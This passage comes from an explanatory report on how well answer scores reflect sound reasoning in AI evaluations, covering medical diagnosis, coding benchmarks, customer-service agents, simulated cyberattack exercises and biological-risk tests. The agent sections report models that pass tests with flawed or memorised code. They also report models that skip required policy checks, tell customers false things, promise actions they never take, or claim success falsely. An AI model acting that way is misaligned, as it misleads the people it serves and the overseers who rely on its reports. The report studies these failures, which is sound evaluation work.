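Graders have more to check in medical reasoning than in mathematics, where a step is usually wrong because it does not follow from earlier ones. Under the annotation guide in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), a step is incorrect if it states something clinically wrong, contradicts the case, misinterprets a finding, recommends an inappropriate next step or could mislead someone making a decision.

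In *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging*, GPT-5 assigned a patient the correct stage for spread to the lymph nodes, but its explanation cited a cancerous node in the abdomen that did not exist. *Critique of impure reason*, a review, reports that clinicians found other errors in reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which misused laboratory values and drug mechanisms and held on to a first impression despite contrary findings.

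Omissions are harder to grade than false statements because the grader has no sentence to mark wrong. Suppose a model correctly attributes a patient's chest pain to acid reflux but never considers a heart attack. Every sentence may be true, yet the same reasoning would be dangerous for a patient who was having a heart attack. To catch this, a grader needs a list of what a sound rationale should include. A scoring scheme in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) gives no marks for alternative diagnoses if the model leaves out ones that physicians considered, even if those were easy to exclude.

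Omissions also seem more common than false statements. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), about 90% of the steps leading models write are consistent with medical knowledge, but their reasoning is typically only 70–80% complete. The survey adds that a model can still reach the right diagnosis in a straightforward case if it identifies the main clues.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

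The closest later comparison suggests that the gap between grading answers and grading reasoning has narrowed. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Singh and Chandrasekhar, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 203 questions from a 2024 exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. The model gave a brief rationale and one reference with each answer, and got 78.3% of the answers right. A reviewer compared the rationales for 44 randomly chosen correct answers with the official explanations, and gave 42 of them full marks. The other two make the false-positive share 4.5% of the sample, so counting only correct answers with full-mark rationales would lower GPT-5's score by about 4 points. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 with vision were 35.5% and 29 points.

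Much of that difference may come from the grading. Most of the flaws that Jin and colleagues found were in image descriptions, which Singh and Chandrasekhar did not ask for. The 12.4% rate of flaws in the reasoning section alone is a fairer comparison. Singh and Chandrasekhar's 4.5% comes from only 44 answers, so chance could explain the remaining difference. GPT-5's references were less reliable than its reasoning. For seven of the 44 correct answers, the cited source was apparently invented or did not support the claim. If such a reference disqualified an answer, the false-positive share would be 16–20% and the gap 12–16 points.

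Models may still be weak at describing images. Gu and colleagues found correct answers justified by image features that did not exist, but did not count how many such answers there were. None of these studies repeated Jin and colleagues' three-part grading on a newer model, so a narrower gap between answer and reasoning accuracy is likely for written exam questions but unproven for images.

Other recent studies score reasoning on a different scale from answer accuracy, so one score cannot be subtracted from the other. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) used *MedThink-Bench*, a set of 500 difficult questions for which ten medical experts wrote out the steps that each answer requires. Experts then counted how many of those steps appeared in the rationales of 12 models. OpenAI's o3 had the best answer score, 69.2%,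 but not the best reasoning score. Google's MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model, covered 75.9% of the steps but got only 38.4% of the answers right. Under this measure, models get credit for required steps even when their answers are wrong, and false statements do not lower the score if the required steps are also there.

A model can also reason soundly but give the wrong final answer. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians annotated 200 solutions to rare cases. The paper reports a 68.6% mismatch in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

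In practice, clinicians must also decide which tests to order. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases in which the model had to request information one item at a time, over three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 32 models, also graded 1,008 rationales on a 10-point scale designed for clinicians. It rated 91% high-quality and found errors in 8.8%, but only 41.6% of the diagnoses in the last round were fully correct.

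The rationales scored so well partly because Claude judged each one against the information the model had already requested and did not count incomplete investigation as an error. In the last round, the models requested only 26% of the available information. A model that never ordered a crucial genetic test could therefore write a faultless explanation of an incomplete diagnosis. An author checked only 50 of Claude's ratings.

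*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) graded 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, at each stage of 29 cases. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. They often failed more than 80% of the questions about that list, partly because a single missing or extra condition counted as a failure. The researchers also left optional reasoning modes off. Average accuracy was about 21 points higher on the final diagnosis than on the differential diagnosis.

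It is still uncertain whether longer reasoning improves the quality of models' clinical reasoning. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare six leading models with and without extended thinking, with results expected in winter 2027.

### Why physicians disagree and routes differ

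Physicians agree with each other less about reasoning than judges of contest proofs do. The 90% agreement in the Open Proof Corpus corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8 if between a third and two thirds of the proofs were correct. The physicians in Jin and colleagues' study reached kappas of 0.47 to 0.70. Agha and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.56 for an established scale that clinicians use to rate other people's reasoning.

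Physicians can disagree even when they have all seen the same evidence, whereas pointing out an overlooked error can settle most disagreements about a proof. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a Japanese study in which 12 hospital panels recommended treatments for the same 50 simulated cancer patients. On average, the panels matched the central experts' recommendations 62% of the time, and less often when the evidence for a treatment was weak. Patients also differ in how much toxicity they will accept for a chance of living longer, so two treatment plans can both be right.

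Even when a case has only one correct diagnosis, there may be several sound ways to reach it. One of Bajwa and colleagues' cases describes a man with sudden chest pain, a heart murmur and weak pulses in both legs. One clinician might recognise this combination as a sign of a tear in the aorta. Another might start with the most common causes of chest pain, find that they do not explain the weak pulses, and order a scan. If the first clinician wrote the reference steps, the second clinician's reasoning would not include several of them.

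Low step scores are hard to interpret. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a model judge measured what share of the clinicians' reasoning steps appeared in a model's rationale. The missing steps could include serious omissions, harmless shortcuts or parts of a different route to the diagnosis.

Dropping the reference steps causes a worse problem. When Zhou, Xie and colleagues used a model to grade rationales without them, the grader gave every model a score between 82% and 91%, and its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking. With the reference steps, the two rankings nearly matched. Zhou, He and colleagues propose scoring general qualities instead, such as whether a rationale identifies missing information and compares reasonable alternatives. Under their scheme, a response fails if it contains an unsafe recommendation or invented evidence, regardless of its other scores.

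### Outcomes for patients or sound rationales

Arguably, none of this matters much if patients do well. A patient needs the right treatment, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. As in the logic experiments, an error in the written reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean that the model reached the right answer by luck.

But this argument supports clinical trials rather than answer scores, because choosing the right option in an exam is not a patient outcome either. Zhou, He and colleagues agree that outcomes are crucial, but point out that they can take a long time to appear and depend on later care. Until outcomes are known, evaluators have to judge the reasoning as well.

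A wrong rationale can also mislead the clinician on the next decision. In the oesophageal cancer case, GPT-5 gave the correct stage, but a doctor who planned radiotherapy from its explanation might have targeted a healthy part of the abdomen. A convincing explanation can make such errors harder to catch. Braitsch and colleagues cite evidence that AI explanations can make health professionals rely too heavily on a model.

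A model's accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how clinicians will use it. Agha and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outscored them by 16%.

The problem remains without a clinician, because a model that manages a case over several rounds builds on its own earlier conclusions. In Braitsch and colleagues' test, 66% of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round were not fully correct in the last, compared with 51% of those that were correct at first. Harder cases may account for some of that difference.

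## Software, security exercises and agent tasks

In some tests, a model edits code, changes customer records or breaks into a simulated computer network. A program then checks the end state, which serves as the final answer. Whether flawed work can pass depends on what the program checks.

| Task | What counts as success | How flawed work can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Hidden tests pass | The tests miss a bug, or the code works but is too poor to use |
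| Customer service | The database matches the expected result | The agent skips a required check or tells the customer something false |
| Security exercise | The model submits a secret string | The string is exposed by mistake, or someone has published it |

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a human fixed it. A solution counts only if it passes every hidden test, and nobody reads the code to grade it. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works.

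In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know which changes came from AI.

On average, the models' test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers would have accepted their changes. If acceptance is the standard for V, this difference is the gap, and the false-positive share calculated from the review counts is about 60%. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which narrowed the gap to 24.2 points. This is the correction for unreliable graders described earlier, with the added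 assumption that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they sometimes do, the true gap is wider than 24.2 points.

Some rejected changes fixed the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The unadjusted gap was 23.8 points under a milder standard, which counted a change if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

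METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail good solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

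In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the problem's tests come from a change that fixed three.

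These 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in problems that a model could fail even if it did the work correctly.

Some models solved such problems anyway because they had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. The resulting code may be correct, but it is poor evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

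The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged 249 tasks (34%) to be broken. For 9.4% of the 731 tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Most of the other flaws made it harder for correct work to pass.

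The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails fewer than 20% of the tasks, so the tasks it passed must include some that the engineers called broken, amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Its solutions to those tasks could be sound, incomplete or memorized, and the score does not distinguish between them. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after this audit.

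### Building the review into the score

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, tries to grade code as a maintainer would. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers wrote the tasks and marking criteria for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted share of the points.

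The graders run hidden tests and check whether the model changed only the files it needed to. They also run the model's own tests on the original code, where those tests must fail, since a test that passes on broken code does not detect the fault. A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names in the solution so that a good solution is not rejected over a function name. Another model judges qualities such as readability.

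One task asks for a new function to print all of the program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output is correct, so a test of its behaviour would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends its output, these warnings will be split between two places. A blocker requires the function to handle the whole message, so this solution scores zero.

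Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The table shows five of the eight models in Cognition's comparison.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
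| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The eight models in Cognition's comparison are within 11 points of each other on the older version and spread over 28 points on the new one.

A zero can come from a failed test or from poor design, so these scores do not measure how much working code a maintainer would refuse. The drop in scores between versions does not measure this either, because the versions use different tasks. Measuring it would require a separate score for the hidden tests alone on the same tasks.

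### Successes that broke the rules

Agents can also pass customer-service tests without following the rules. Suppose an airline's policy requires the agent to check that a booking is eligible for a refund before cancelling it. If the booking happens to be eligible, an agent that skips the check leaves the same database record as one that does it.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this kind of thing happens on τ-bench, a test with an airline and an online shop. The agent receives the company's policies and tools for reading and changing its records, while GPT-4.1 plays the customer. Three models attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then read each conversation, along with the policy and the expected result, and applied six checks:

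- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were true.
- It had done what it told the customer it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Cao and colleagues call a success "corrupt" if it fails any of six checks. In the table, A is the benchmark's ordinary success rate, and V counts only successes that pass all six checks. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

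| Setting | Model | A | V | Gap (points) | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 21 | 27% |
| Shop | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 52 | 76% |
| Shop | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 34 | 56% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 16 | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 18 | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 31 | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral succeeds more often than Kimi by the ordinary measure but less often once the checks apply. The checks lower consistency even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

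Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to do something once the customer had agreed, then never did it. Such a run can still count as a success if the promised action was not part of the expected result.

The six checks give a false statement the same weight as a forbidden action, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The percentages in their airline breakdown correspond to 37 violations for GPT-5, 13 of which were actions that broke the policy. GPT-5 had about 120 successful airline runs, so at most 11% of them involved such an action. The same calculation gives at most 15% for Kimi and 29% for Mistral. Most of the corrupt successes therefore came from what the agents told customers or failed to do for them. These faults are still serious in customer service, where a person may act on a false statement about a refund.

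The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting and confirmed about 94–95% of them for each model, so false alarms explain little of the gap. They did not report a similar check for violations that GPT-5 missed. V may therefore be too high, particularly for GPT-5, which graded its own work.

The reading also exposed faults in the benchmark. Sometimes the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry out the action, and the unchanged database matched the expected result. In other cases, an agent failed the database check because it took a legitimate alternative that the task's designers had not considered.

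An agent can also tell the customer it has succeeded when it has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies these cases, which a check of the end state does catch.

### What a pass-or-fail score hides in security exercises

In security exercises, answer-only scoring mainly understates what a model can do. The model usually has to break into a test system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. A flag of 32 random hexadecimal characters has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, compared with 1,000 possible answers on the AIME. In the simple model of the gap, g is effectively zero, so A and V are nearly equal.

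A captured flag is also strong evidence that the earlier steps worked. Each stage of an attack typically provides the access the next one needs, so a failed stage stops the attack. Graders of a written biological procedure, by contrast, don't carry it out. Like a formal proof, a security exercise leaves little room for a step that only sounds right. The model may still have taken a route the designers didn't intend, or found a flag they left exposed by mistake.

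Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that completes every step except the last gets zero, the same as a model that completes none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also counts completed steps. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed the attack, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no progress over those eighteen months. But with the same budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run by any model at any budget completed 22 steps.

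The first full completions came in April 2026. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, or more than half of the attack.

A simple calculation shows why full completions appear so late. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps, and an attempt ends at the first failure:

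| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the number of steps it completes, but a tester who runs ten attempts would probably see no full completion at either rate. Raising it from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the rate of full completion. A pass-or-fail score can therefore stay at zero for a long time and then climb within a few months, even if the model's skill has been improving steadily. This calculation illustrates the pattern but does not predict results, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them.

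Counting completed steps can exaggerate how close a model is to finishing, because later steps may be harder. The best run in the earlier study completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%.

Limits on computing also make both scoring methods understate ability. In the same study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in a separate set of shorter exercises, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

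That report also describes a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. In the earlier study, the most recent models had averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps in AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

AISI has since built harder exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes one with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models solved it in every completed run by exploiting unintended weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but readers cannot tell from that result alone whether it failed at the start or near the end.

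## Tests of hazardous biological knowledge scored by answers

AI companies test whether a model could help someone cause mass harm with a biological weapon, and the results help them decide which safeguards the model needs. They rely heavily on written questions with reference answers because they cannot let the model carry out an attack and check the result, the way testers do in a security exercise.

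Anthropic's lower threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons. Its higher threshold is whether a model could replace the rare expertise needed to create new ones. According to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as having reached the lower threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk, with safeguards adapted to each model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the company added filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge in response to the model's test scores.

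### Three tests and their scores

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published more than 4,000 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public test cannot contain dangerous information, so the questions cover knowledge that comes before it, lies close to it or forms one part of it. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, which supports using the public questions as a stand-in for more sensitive ones.

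The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, especially troubleshooting. In the recommended format, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Flipping a coin for each statement would give the correct answer 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten.

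ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research questions. It presents published laboratory protocols with errors added, and the model has to work out what went wrong. The original version is multiple choice. xAI has since used an open-ended version in which the model must name the single most important mistake, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* also lists an open-ended one.

The table combines xAI's April 2026 results with those in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published later that year. Both sets of results come from models without their usual safeguards.

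| Test | Human baseline | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology questions | 61% | 91% | 90.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 54% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% | 79% | – |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | – | – | 79.6% |

The human baselines are less demanding than they look. xAI warns that they probably underestimate experts who have worked on a question's specific topic. The VCT experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Even Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions in Li and colleagues' tests, so beating the 61% baseline is weak evidence of expertise.

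VCT scores also exaggerate differences in knowledge, because misjudging one statement makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, the experts' 22% would correspond to judging 81% of statements correctly, and Grok 4.6's 67.4% to judging 95% correctly. The model would still be clearly ahead, but the experts would know far more than their score suggests.

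### Correcting for guesses and surface cues

WMDP scores need the same correction for blind guessing as the four-option medical questions. With k as the share of answers the model knows:

k = (A − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

For a score of 70%, k is 60%, because blind guesses on the other 40% of questions add 10 points.

The formula assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge is right 25% of the time. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows that this is too low for WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time when shown the options without the questions. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). With independent random guesses, all three would have been right on only about 20.

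Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for at least one of the models, Llama 3.3, because its reported training data ends before WMDP's release.

The next table repeats the correction with higher success rates on unknown questions, using the general formula k = (A − c) ÷ (1 − c), where c is that success rate.

| Reported score | Known, if c = 25% (blind guessing) | Known, if c = 46% (longest option) | Known, if c = 55% (best score from options alone) |
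|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 48% | 28% | 14% |
| 70% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| 90% | 87% | 81% | 78% |

The choice of c affects middling scores a lot and high scores much less. The last column probably corrects too much, because a model can use real knowledge to answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an everyday example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A test-taker might choose the can because it is the only drink, or might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can for that reason, which is close to answering the question as intended.

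Another experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows how much cues can inflate a score. The researchers trained a model from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from its training data. It still scored 39.9% on the full set of biology questions, which the blind-guessing formula converts to 20% known. It scored 34.7% on the 868 questions that remained after the researchers removed the 405 with usable cues. When they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, its performance fell to about chance. That format is harder, so it may understate the model's knowledge, but much of the apparent 20% probably came from seeing the options.

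A model can also score high because the wrong options are easy to rule out. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on questions with few options often did worse with 100. The drop came more from the difficulty of telling similar options apart than from the longer prompt.

### What a correct answer leaves untested

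A perfect score on WMDP shows only that a model knows separate facts. Li and colleagues caution that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

A troubleshooting question is closer to practical work, but its format can still help a model find the answer. Suppose a bread recipe calls for mixing the yeast with boiling water, and a multiple-choice question asks why the dough did not rise. If only one option mentions the water temperature, a model might choose it without knowing how much heat yeast can survive. The question also reveals that something went wrong, which the model might not have noticed from the recipe alone.

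The open-ended version of ProtocolQA removes the answer options but still reveals that there is a mistake. Grok 4.6 did worse on it than Grok 4.5, which had scored 87.0%. But on xAI's multiple-choice selection of practical LAB-Bench questions, Grok 4.6 scored 80.7%, up from 71.1% for Grok 4.5. The questions differ, so the format may not be the cause, but a developer with only one of these results would have reached a different conclusion about which model was better at laboratory problems depending on which test it had used.

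In 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI judged the VCT substantially more informative than WMDP and ProtocolQA because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. Epoch AI compared many WMDP questions to a science quiz. It also doubted that ProtocolQA's planted errors resemble real ones, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol.

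Epoch AI found two larger omissions in written tests. They don't measure the manual skill that people acquire by doing experiments, and they hardly measure whether someone could obtain a suitable laboratory. Epoch AI was unsure how much lacking either would hinder an attacker. Expert virologists do not seem to regard a lack of manual skill as a much greater obstacle than others, and many people already have access to laboratories.

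Many of the companies' other tests were too poorly described for outsiders to judge. In one trial, people with only internet access scored 25%, and Anthropic set its danger threshold at five times that score. This put the threshold at 125%, and the company had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Epoch AI accepted that publishing some details could help attackers, but thought companies also withheld harmless ones.

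### Novices working with AI on a computer

Testing a model alone does not show what a person could do with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench. One group could use several leading models of 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task and 90 minutes for a VCT question.

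On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for those without it and 22.2% for experts using the internet. Across all benchmarks, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy (1 to 19) by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

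Zhang and colleagues had participants submit their best guess and their confidence in it every 30 minutes, rather than only a final answer. People stopped when their time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. On most benchmarks, the scores of novices with AI rose over time, while the scores of those without it barely changed. Scoring only the first checkpoint would therefore have understated how much the models helped.

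This record shows how A changed during the work, but not whether the reasoning improved. A participant who copies a model's revised answer gets the same score as one who understands the problem. About 80% of the participants who had AI asked it directly for answers to key questions, although 83% also tried to verify its responses.

Participants often could not tell which answers were right. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with roughly 35% for the others. Novices also made poor use of the models. On LAB-Bench, novices with AI scored 42.2%, while the best model alone scored 60.5%.

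The VCT comparison rests on only ten people, most without a science background, who alternated between working with and without AI. They covered 60 VCT questions, with two people assigned to each. Some participants in the study had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than other novices. All the tasks took place on a computer, so the study does not show whether AI would have helped in a laboratory.

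Novices got no significant benefit from AI on one task, a long virology design exercise in which those with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the paper that described the underlying method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having AI. The AI group may therefore have done better on other tasks partly by finding the right source.

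### What low and high scores permit

Because V cannot exceed A, a model that gets 10% of the answers right has solved at most 10% of the questions with sound reasoning. A low score is therefore evidence that the model cannot reliably do what the questions require, even if no one reads its reasoning.

This holds only if the testers measured the best the model can do. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a safety-trained model can score zero on a question it could easily answer. For its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used versions of the model with and without safeguards, gave it tools, refined the prompts after studying failures, and reported the highest score among several versions. Reporting the highest score may slightly overstate the model's usual performance, but it makes a low result more reassuring.

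A model that fails WMDP from memory might do much better with a search engine. In *Deep Ignorance*, models that had never seen the documents filtered out of their training data could still use such information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

The limit also applies only to the model working alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may have helped them. But people using AI can also do better than a model alone by asking follow-up questions, comparing several models and looking things up.

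If the answer score A is 90%, V could be anything from 0% to 90%. The gaps between A and V measured in other fields vary too much to estimate V by subtracting a standard amount from A. xAI and Anthropic report only answer scores for the VCT. Correcting for guessing does not give V, because it estimates how many answers a model knows, and a model can know an answer but explain it wrongly.

For these reasons, Epoch AI considers low scores a good sign that a model adds little risk, but finds high scores highly ambiguous. It gives more weight to a high score on VCT than on the other tests because VCT's questions are difficult and practical, but it is still sceptical of inferring real-world help from multiple-choice tests.

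Companies draw different conclusions from similar results. Anthropic treats a VCT score as a notable warning if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, but protocols that biologists wrote with its help averaged 4.3 errors serious enough to make the whole procedure fail. Grok 4.6 scored three times the expert average, but xAI placed it below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses) and concluded that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained. Neither score shows that a model can guide someone through a complete procedure.

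A company can reasonably add safeguards when the evidence of danger is ambiguous. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Epoch AI found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. Waiting for proof would mean releasing a possibly dangerous model without protection, while acting early mainly costs money and inconveniences legitimate users.

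As models improve, high scores become less useful for comparing them, and a test that every new model passes cannot show which ones need stronger safeguards. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored 90.9% and 90.0% on WMDP's biology questions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report omits the chemical and biological tests on which Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the ceiling.

### When a wrong answer still helps

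A low answer score can also hide useful help. If a model selects all three true statements in a VCT question and one false one, it gets no credit, although it judged most of the statements correctly. To detect such cases, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections someone would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Novices with AI were closer to the right answer than those without it at every checkpoint, on all three benchmarks with this format.

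The same thing can happen with an open-ended question. Suppose a model examines the failed bread recipe and suggests three possible mistakes: too little salt, water that was too hot, and an oven that was too cool. If it names the oven as the most important, the grader marks the answer wrong. An experienced baker would dismiss the salt and the oven and correct the water temperature. A and V are both zero for this question, even though the model's reasoning contained what the baker needed. Physicians found similar cases, where the correct diagnosis appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its final answer.

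V ≤ A therefore limits how often a model supplies a sound and complete solution, but not how often it supplies a useful idea. A useful idea in a flawed solution may help a trained biologist, who may need only a hint and can discard the errors, more than a novice, who is more likely to follow the wrong suggestion. However, several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most in fields the user knew least about. One cautioned that this impression might arise partly because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field.

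## Hazardous plans and procedures scored step by step

A written plan has no short answer for a grader to match, and evaluators cannot test a plan for a biological weapon by carrying it out, so they grade the written steps. A points score can mislead, though. Suppose the earlier bread recipe has 20 steps, and its only mistake is mixing the yeast with boiling water. It earns 95% of the points, but the bread won't rise. So some evaluators also count critical errors, which are mistakes that alone would make the whole attempt fail.

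### Points and critical errors

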